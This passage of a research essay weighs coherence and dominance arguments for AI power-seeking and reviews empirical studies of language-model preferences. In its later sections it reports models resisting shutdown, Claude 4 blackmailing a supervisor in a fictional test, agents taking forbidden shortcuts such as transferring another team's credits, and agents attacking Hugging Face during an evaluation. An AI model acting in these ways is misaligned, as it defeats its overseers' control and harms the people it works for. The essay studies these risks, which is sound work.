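4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

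Carlsmith originally gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. He raised the second figure to more than 10% in 2022. The original figures imply that, if the first premise is true, the probability that the other five are all true is about 8%. He concentrates on power-seeking because other kinds of damage are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup.

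He tries not to rely on utility maximisation, and says it need not be helpful to understand his planning systems as maximising expected utility. In his sense, a system plans if it uses a model of what its actions lead to and chooses those whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, or if it behaves similarly enough for us to predict it in the same way. The criteria may be complicated and may change with the circumstances. A unanimity agent that compares whole plans would qualify, and so would a bargaining agent. A robot that twitches at random would not, so Shah's point that twitching maximises some utility function doesn't affect this argument.

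Carlsmith supports premises 3 and 4 with a version of instrumental convergence, though the coherence premise might have supported them instead. If a system makes plans in pursuit of objectives that people didn't intend, by default we should expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances, because having more options makes the system more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers. Most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

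The cheque is almost a case of dominance, because crossing the street interferes with almost nothing that anyone cares about. Carlsmith says that agents have an incentive to gain power "other things equal". In the dominance argument, that condition means that the agent loses nothing by any of its standards.

Dominance also fits the way he defines alignment. A system is fully aligned with respect to power only if it wouldn't seek power in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the physical conditions of our universe, so a single bad input is enough for it to fail. If none of a system's standards counts against unauthorised power, there is almost certainly some possible situation in which it could get useful power without giving anything up, and dominance predicts that it would take it. But premise 4 concerns the situations that deployed systems will actually face. Most opportunities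 for power in those situations will involve giving something up or taking a risk, and then dominance often makes no prediction.

Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes a possible exception, a system that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but plans to supply only one during certain storms. The system might never consider plans that involve seizing power, perhaps because training punished such behaviour whenever anyone saw it. Carlsmith thinks this would be good news but doubts that it is easy to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful according to its own model of the world. Alternatively, its objectives might rate those plans very low, and then it would have no reason to seize power.

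Older arguments assumed coherence, but Carlsmith assumes robust planning: a system will seek power by default if it can tell that power would promote its objectives. He thinks this is one of the most likely places for his argument to mislead, because people may confuse weaker and stronger senses of "planning". For a system with several standards, "promote its objectives" is also ambiguous, since power may promote one objective and set back another. His argument doesn't need the coherence premise, but without it the argument predicts less about such systems.

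### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the informal reasoning on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves through a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. An optimal policy earns the highest total. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

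POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

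Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. In their main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The rooms have the same layout, except that the agent can't remain in one spot in the left room. Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right strictly better. Each reassignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. Some reassignments favour right both before and after the swap, so more reassignments favour right than left.

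Shutdown is optimal much less often. Suppose an agent cares about its average reward in the long run, can reach and remain in any of 1,000 states, and gets a different reward in each. If one of these states is shutdown, it is the best of them in only 1 of every 1,000 ways of reassigning the rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

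The theorems assume an optimal agent, which is a kind of expected-utility maximiser, and don't show why an AI system would be one. A sound coherence theorem could have helped explain that. If we knew nothing else about an agent, learning that its preferences were coherent would also be some evidence that it would keep its options open. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fix a utility function, apart from its scale and zero point, and relabelling the outcomes changes the preferences and the utility function in the same way. So the share of relabelled coherent preferences that favour staying alive equals the share of reassigned utility functions that do.

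This holds for some kinds of preferences but not others. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three steps. Pressing the left button at the first step shuts it down, after which its presses do nothing. If it survives, each of the four possible pairs of remaining presses takes it to a different place. If it cares only about where it ends up, shutdown is one of five possible endings, so it is best in a fifth of the reassignments. But if it cares about its whole history of button presses, four of the eight possible histories begin with shutdown, so shutdown is best in half of the reassignments and the tendency to survive disappears. This is another form of Shah's objection, and it shows that the result depends on what the agent cares about as well as on the axioms.

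A tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that makes it favour the first set, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour the second. If n rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and a maximiser dies under two of them and survives under four. A rule that picks an ending at random also tends to survive, but one that always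 picks death can't be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because people will want to use them for many different tasks.

That the random rule passes the test shows how little such a tendency may involve. An agent that picks endings at random survives two times out of three, but it would give up nothing to survive. The unanimity agent falls between this rule and the maximiser. Suppose it has n utility functions, each of which ranks the three endings at random, and it must pick one ending outright. The cherry beats death on every function with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and so does the apple. Both do with probability (1/3)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them dominates death is therefore

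2 × (1/2)ⁿ − (1/3)ⁿ,

and the chance that death dominates both is (1/3)ⁿ.

| Utility functions | Must survive | Must die | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.111 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.750 |

An agent that chooses at random among undominated endings survives two thirds of the time in every row, because its rule treats the three endings alike. Completeness therefore doesn't change how often such agents survive, but it does change how often they strictly prefer to survive, and so how often they would give something up to survive.

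### Who has the burden of proof?

Some people who worry about AI risk think the attention to axioms is misplaced. They argue that a machine that can have large effects on the world is dangerous by default, because we would welcome only a few of the large effects it could have. They think anyone who says a powerful system is safe because its preferences are incomplete has to prove it. They also argue that a tie-breaking rule would complete such an agent's preferences and usually leave it simpler and just as capable. And if Petersen's rule does protect an agent from losses, the agent will tend to get what it wants, which may not be what we want.

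Their critics answer that the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that powerful systems are dangerous by default, because it leaves open how likely intelligence is to be combined with bad goals. To reach that conclusion, one has to assume that we know almost nothing about which goals training will produce, and even weak evidence about training could change the odds. The critics also ask which property makes a "powerful" agent dangerous, since calling an agent "powerful" may already imply that it has complete preferences.

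The point about tie-breaking shows that for a capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is a similar agent with complete ones. It doesn't show that anyone will build the second agent, or that training will turn the first into the second. The point about Petersen's rule is stronger. The neutral agent that steals shows that a system can achieve its goals despite gaps in its preferences, and none of the money-pump arguments gives a reason to expect such gaps to make theft less attractive.

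The burden of proof depends on the claim. A developer who argues that a system is safe to deploy because its preferences have gaps should show that the gaps exist, that they are where safety requires them, and that they will last. Someone who predicts a catastrophe should show why the system would have goals that lead to one. Pointing out that most large effects are bad isn't enough, because that argument treats the system's goals as a random draw, much as the power-seeking theorems do.

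### From useful goals to catastrophic ones

Thorstad separates three claims that people often make under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

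In Bostrom's definition, the first claim implies the second. Thorstad objects that the first is about goals, while the second is about agents, which usually have more than one goal, as his bank robbery example showed. He mentions only in passing that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume something like expected-utility maximisation, and he sets that problem aside. So his main objections would hold even if the coherence argument were sound.

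Thorstad discusses a 2025 version of Carlsmith's argument, which uses misalignment to reach the third claim. But he points out that slight misalignment isn't enough. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but doesn't threaten humanity. A dangerous system would need either to care far too little about people losing control, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or to care so much about something else that what it could achieve would outweigh the harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

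These two conditions are natural for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose a system that runs a company could seize control from people, which would raise its score for profit from 10 to 1,000 and lower its score for human control from 10 to 0. A system that maximises a weighted sum of these scores will leave people in control only if it gives human control more than 99 times as much weight as profit. The required weight rises with the possible profit.

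Rapid swamping can't happen to a unanimity agent in the same way. If the agent has a weak aversion to disempowering people, its preferences neither require nor forbid it to seize control, however large or small the gain in profit, as with the fraud considered earlier. The aversion means the agent doesn't have to seize control for the sake of profit, but it still might, depending on how it chooses when its preferences don't settle the matter. A developer might find it easier to control that choice than to get the weights right, but the dominance argument gives no reason to think so.

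Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals as bad as the argument needs. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value keys for their own sake, but notes that it was a very simple system. Language models understand instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

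This is weak evidence about what a system would do when working on its own. The question tests whether the model can recognise an outrageous plan described to it, and a dangerous system might be able to do that too. Thorstad is right, though, that none of the misdirected goals he considers comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity. Premises 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's argument need a reason to expect much worse goals than those, and neither coherence nor dominance provides one.

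### Sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that is already trying to take power from humanity, but it doesn't explain why the agent would want that power. The conjecture about accumulating resources would help, but Turner and colleagues say little to support it.

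His best-known objection replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, in the theorem's sense of "most".

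If we accept that conclusion, we can deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If we reject it, presumably we think any sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But then we have dropped the assumption that every reassignment of rewards is to be treated alike, and without it we can't infer that an agent will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is one state among many.

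This seems right as an objection to counting relabelled states, but it has less force against arguments in which one set of options really contains another. An agent that stays outside Dreamland but can enter at any time has all of Dreamland's options and more. If waiting has no downside, the first of Tarsney's propositions implies that a random agent is more likely to keep the choice open than to enter for good. The dominance argument is similar because it compares what a given agent could do with more resources and with less, and adding ten thousand sheep to one side of that comparison doesn't help an agent that cares about none of them.

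Thorstad also objects that how an agent would behave with reassigned values is little evidence of how it will behave with its actual ones. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the values, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values would make him a criminal. But adding these options makes him no more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and weren't assigned at random.

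Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The risk then depends on how reliably training gives a system the values its designers intended, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn, even from imperfect training data, that it would be better to shut down than to disempower humanity. But a system may learn what people value without coming to value it, and according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone won't make it do so.

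The dominance argument avoids this objection because it includes no claim about the values the agent might have had. But applying it requires knowing the agent's actual standards, and a theorem about random agents appeals to people because they don't know them.

### What Gallow finds

Gallow also starts from an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases its choices. One bias is towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a fair coin toss between C and D, and we draw the four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best with probability 7/24 (about 0.29), while A and B are each best with probability 17/48 (about 0.35). The coin toss is less likely to be best because averaging two utilities pulls the result towards the middle, and the best of several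 options tends to have a high utility.

Gallow finds a second bias, towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom had predicted. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options. But Gallow denies that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose whatever promotes its survival or brings it more resources. Critics reply that his models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources. A single choice can't show the benefit of being in a better position later, which is the main reason to want resources.

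The criticism has some force, because Tarsney gets odds better than even by looking at what an agent can do after its first choice. But his result requires the agent to keep every option it had before, and Gallow has a reason to doubt that disempowering humanity would meet this condition, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A system that cared about trading with people, learning from them or competing against them might lose something by disempowering them. If a takeover did worse by even one such standard, dominance would not favour it, although a maximiser might still consider the loss worthwhile.

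As Tarsney observes, Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that the case for convergent power-seeking lacks support. They don't claim to have shown that AI systems won't seek power. Thorstad takes Gallow's results and his own to mean that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them.

### How far dominance gets, and what is missing

The dominance argument is most useful for the second of Thorstad's three claims, Goal Pursuit. It assumes something like Goal Realization for each of an agent's standards. It answers Thorstad's objection about competing goals in cases where taking a resource sets back none of the agent's goals. A person with his scruples won't rob the bank but will pick up the cheque, and this difference doesn't depend on whether the person's preferences are complete. So dominance supports a restricted form of Goal Pursuit,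 in which agents with a wide range of goals will take useful resources when doing so is no worse by any of their standards.

A dominance argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would also have to assume that permanently disempowering humanity is no worse by any of the system's standards and better by at least one. That is a very strong claim about what the system cares about. It would be true of a system that cared only about paperclips and could take over at no risk, but not of one with even a slight aversion to harming people, deceiving them or breaking the law, if a takeover involved any of these. A coherence theorem wouldn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, because a utility function can satisfy the axioms while giving enormous weight to people's control over their future.

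The scale of a system's goals also matters. If a single data centre is enough for the system to reach the maximum on every one of its standards, a second is no better for it. Dominance therefore favours taking control of the world's resources only if more resources would still improve the system's results on at least one standard at the point where people lose control. An expected-utility maximiser with modest goals would likewise have no reason to go further, unless extra resources made it slightly more certain of success.

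An AI system that seeks a lot of resources or power doesn't necessarily harm anyone by getting them. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek power tend to disempower other agents. They measure power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales. A system that builds solar panels in an empty desert gains resources without taking any from people, but one that outbids hospitals for electricity takes electricity the hospitals could have used.

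Tarsney describes three ways a superhuman system that valued power might cause a catastrophe. It might succeed in gaining power, which would leave humanity without any. It might use its power to achieve goals that are themselves catastrophic, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best way to gain power might be to kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten it. Each route requires its own evidence about the system's abilities and about how far its interests conflict with ours. The argument also works only if the tendency to seek power is hard to remove with confidence before deployment. Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the argument, because it isn't yet clear that aligning AI systems will be hard.

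Carlsmith gives an example of how conflict can add to the demand for resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get past the barricades. The hiders then learned to take the ramps first and lock them away, though the ramps were of no obvious use to them except to keep from the seekers. But the game's rules put the teams in direct competition. Whether AI systems would want to keep resources from people for the same reason depends on whether people could use those resources to frustrate the systems' goals.

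## Do present AI systems seek resources, and are their preferences coherent?

The hide-and-seek agents locked the ramps away because OpenAI rewarded them for winning. A similar explanation could account for much of the evidence about language models.

To separate the coherence argument from the dominance argument, researchers would have to measure both how coherent a system's preferences are and whether it takes resources nobody told it to take. If a system with measurably incoherent preferences takes such resources, coherence isn't necessary for resource-seeking. But this wouldn't show that dominance was the cause, because the system may have learned the habit from training rewards, or its assigned task may call for the resources.

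Dominance predicts a more specific pattern, in which a system takes useful resources when doing so sets back nothing it cares about, but has no reason to take useless ones. So far, researchers have mostly studied coherence and resource-seeking separately.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

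P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The fit improved as models got larger. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each pair. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value they placed on its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This trend is consistent with Grace's idea of a force towards coherence, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training.

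These results are better evidence about Transitivity than about Completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive, consistent answers as a sign of Completeness. But an agent with a preferential gap could also give such answers by applying the same arbitrary rule every time.

The fitted model can also hide a preferential gap. Suppose the plain egg has an average utility of 0, the egg with a dollar has 1, and both have a σ of 0.1. The album has an average of 2 and a σ of 10. The model then predicts that an agent will almost always choose the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, but will choose the album over the plain egg 58% of the time and over the egg with the dollar 54% of the time. Adding the dollar hardly changes how often the agent chooses the album. An agent with a preferential gap would behave in almost the same way, yet the model represents this behavior with a single noisy utility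 function.

Results differ when models can decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared ways of questioning 24 models. When the questions described concrete situations and allowed neutral answers, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference". Neither answer proves that a model has a preferential gap, since "Equal Preference" may mean indifference and "Depends" may mean that the model wants more information. Testing for a gap would require improving one option slightly and asking again.

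*Incoherent Values?* (2026) comes close to doing this. It takes some of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and turns each into a ladder of statements, with the main consideration getting stronger at every step. If a model's preferences are coherent, statements higher up the ladder should win more often against a fixed set of 30 others. Across 100 ladders, the models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. How a ladder fails matters for the dominance argument. A flat win rate could reflect preferential gaps, but a falling one means the model sometimes passes up more of something it seems to want.

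The first premise of the dominance argument is that agents avoid dominated options, and some tests of this premise are lenient. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asks models to choose between investments, some of which offer a higher expected return at lower risk. A model passes the paper's test of monotonicity if its overall ranking puts the better investment first, so a model that chose the worse one four times out of ten could pass. That is a reasonable way to study noisy preferences, but an agent that behaved like this would lose a lot of money.

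### One ranking or several?

A model may be inconsistent because its answers are noisy, or because it doesn't have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models with publicly available weights to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and under four wordings.

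If the answers came from one ranking with equally large noise on every item, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that when x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x beats z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than such noise could explain in nearly every case. For example, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

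A violation of this condition doesn't by itself refute *Utility Engineering*, whose model lets the noise differ between outcomes. The egg and the album violate it. The album beats the egg with the dollar, and the egg with the dollar almost always beats the plain egg, but the album beats the plain egg only 58% of the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman are harder to reconcile with the model because the majority preferences among them form a cycle. In the model, the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time, so such a cycle can't occur.

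Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, chosen at random. In most cases, it predicted answers to unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, but describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took the equivalent of 4.9. The 4.9 figure is less trustworthy because, in tests on simulated data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but not five.

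Some of these rankings are mistakes, so they cannot all be read as the utility functions of a committee. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, yet it took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that nobody has checked the inferred rankings against what happens inside the models.

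If a model drew a new ranking for each choice, it would be easier to exploit than the unanimity agent. Suppose it has two equally likely rankings. One puts the album above both versions of the egg, and the other puts both versions of the egg above the album. Both put the egg with the dollar above the plain egg. If the model starts with the egg and the dollar, it swaps them for the album with probability 1/2, then swaps the album for the plain egg with probability 1/2, so a quarter of the time it ends up with the egg but not the dollar. Thornley's rule would prevent this, but only if the model remembered what it had given up.

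*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that other researchers have extracted value from language models with Dutch books and money pumps. It also cites a test that found widespread violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though fewer when models did more reasoning. So the premise that advanced systems avoid dominated strategies is a prediction about future systems, since some present ones don't.

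A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then gave them writing and translation tasks with a consequence the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which consequence applied found no reliable difference in quality. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from choices with uncertain results, and these described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Both arguments about AI risk concern what systems do, so a utility function fitted to survey answers is weak evidence for either.

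### Do errors become more random as models improve?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) asks whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It divides a system's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

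Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same total error, but its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones,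 though that last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more erratic when a model happened to reason for longer, which may be a sign that it was struggling. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly less erratic, so these results may not conflict with the finding that more reasoning reduces axiom violations.

Error-incoherence also differs from violating the four axioms, because it compares a system's behaviour with what its user wanted, whereas the axioms concern whether the system's preferences fit together. For example, a diner who trades pizzas in the same circle every day violates Transitivity but adds no variance. An expected-utility maximiser can satisfy every axiom and still add variance if it is indifferent between two ways of disobeying its user and tosses a coin to choose.

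A larger share of variance also doesn't mean more erratic behaviour overall. If squared bias falls from 5 to 0.5 and variance from 5 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though variance has fallen by more than two thirds. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results give this some support for the models they tested, all now several generations old. But a system that pursued a bad goal in only 1% of its attempts could still do great harm if it made enough attempts.

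### Do models say they want power?

*Utility Engineering* also measured how strongly the models' fitted utilities favoured outcomes that give an AI system power. The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of their size. Larger models were mostly more opposed to coercive power, although some capable models still favoured it. Greater measured coherence therefore didn't come with a stronger preference for power in general. This counts a little against the step from maximising utility to seeking resources, but stated preferences may not reveal what a model would do to reach some other goal.

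The researchers looked for such instrumental preferences in 20 small scenarios. In each, two starting states had different chances of leading to a good ending rather than a bad one, such as 70% and 20%. Larger models valued the starting states more closely in line with their likely endings. These models can evidently value something as a means to an end, which both arguments require.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that test for instrumental behaviour more directly. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used them to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Another language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

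After training on example answers, the rate was 25.0%. It rose to 38.2% after training on preferred answers, and to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. By the end of training, it had fallen to 11.8%, or 9 of the 76 prompts. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after it.

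So more training towards a goal didn't steadily produce more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for solving a maths problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. They also warn against relying on the exact rates. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and 55% near the peak. Some prompts come close to inviting misbehaviour, such as those asking the model to describe steps that people might not notice.

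These results, together with those of Chawla and colleagues, come closest to the two measurements that would distinguish between the arguments. A model of the same family and size as OLMo-3-7B-Think gave answers to moral dilemmas that fitted 2.4 rankings better than one. If the two models are similar enough, a system without a single stable ranking can still produce some plans for evading shutdown or deceiving people. This suggests coherence isn't necessary for such plans, but OLMo-3-7B-Think only had to write them down, and the prompts may have suggested them.

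### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, the research organisation Palisade reported that some leading models had got round attempts to shut them down so they could continue a series of maths problems. Telling the models to allow the shutdown sharply reduced the resistance but didn't end it in every model. At first sight, this matches Omohundro's prediction.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a different explanation from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The models had been told to finish the problems, and it wasn't clear that the shutdown should come first. When the researchers explained exactly how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting. They also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If a wish to survive had caused the resistance, that news should have made them resist more.

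Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of Palisade's result, though an ambiguous instruction can still lead to dangerous behaviour. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the systems' preferences are complete, since a system that puts its task above an unclear order to stop may have complete preferences, incomplete ones, or just a habit of finishing what it starts.

Tests with more dramatic stories raise another doubt, because the models may have been continuing a story in the way such stories usually go. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models controlled creatures in a simulated world. When the models had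 to fetch treasure through a lethal poison zone, the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems by giving models routine office and engineering jobs in simulated computer systems. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a control that would shut a machine down. Ten models each attempted eight variants of seven jobs, three times per variant. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

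The study is useful here because it varied whether the shortcut helped and whether the rules allowed it. The table gives results for six of the variants.

| Rules on the shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcut useful? | Attempts that used it, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | works | yes | 4 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | works | yes | 4 |
| Vague | works | yes | 14 |
| Permitted | works | yes | 17 |
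| Permitted | works | no | 1 |
| Forbidden | blocked | yes | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless cut its use from 17 attempts to 1. This is evidence that the models took it because it helped with the job, not just because it was available. Stressing the importance of success had no effect.

The low number of attempts, 17, may be little evidence against dominance, which predicts that systems will take useful resources when nothing counts against doing so. In the variants where the official procedure was available, the models completed almost 99% of jobs, so the shortcut could seldom improve the result. Where the official procedure was blocked, the shortcut helped with the job but broke a rule. A system that cared about both had to give up one, and dominance doesn't determine which.

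A direct test of dominance would permit a shortcut and block the official procedure, but none of the eight variants does both. Hardly anyone would be alarmed if a system took the shortcut in such a test, because that would be the only permitted way to do its job.

The models responded differently when the two standards conflicted. In one job, a service was 500 credits short and the official ways of covering the shortfall had failed. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team without the required approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Across the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 attempts to 4.

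These differences could reflect different weights on finishing the job and following the rules, or different ways of choosing when preferences don't determine the choice. Repeating each job many times might help distinguish these explanations. A maximiser that isn't close to indifferent should choose the same way every time, while an agent with a preferential gap might not. Three attempts are too few, because an agent that tossed a fair coin would make the same choice all three times with probability 1/4.

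Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In most cases, the models had tried the official procedure first. However, the jobs were short and simulated, and some models may have detected that they were being tested without reporting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, so the assigned task may explain this incident as well.

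Taking a shortcut to finish one job doesn't establish instrumental convergence. For a stronger test, researchers could give the same system many unrelated jobs, offer it the same spare resource in each, and see whether it keeps the resource when the job doesn't need it. They could then measure preferential gaps in several systems and check whether those with more gaps are any less likely to keep the resource.
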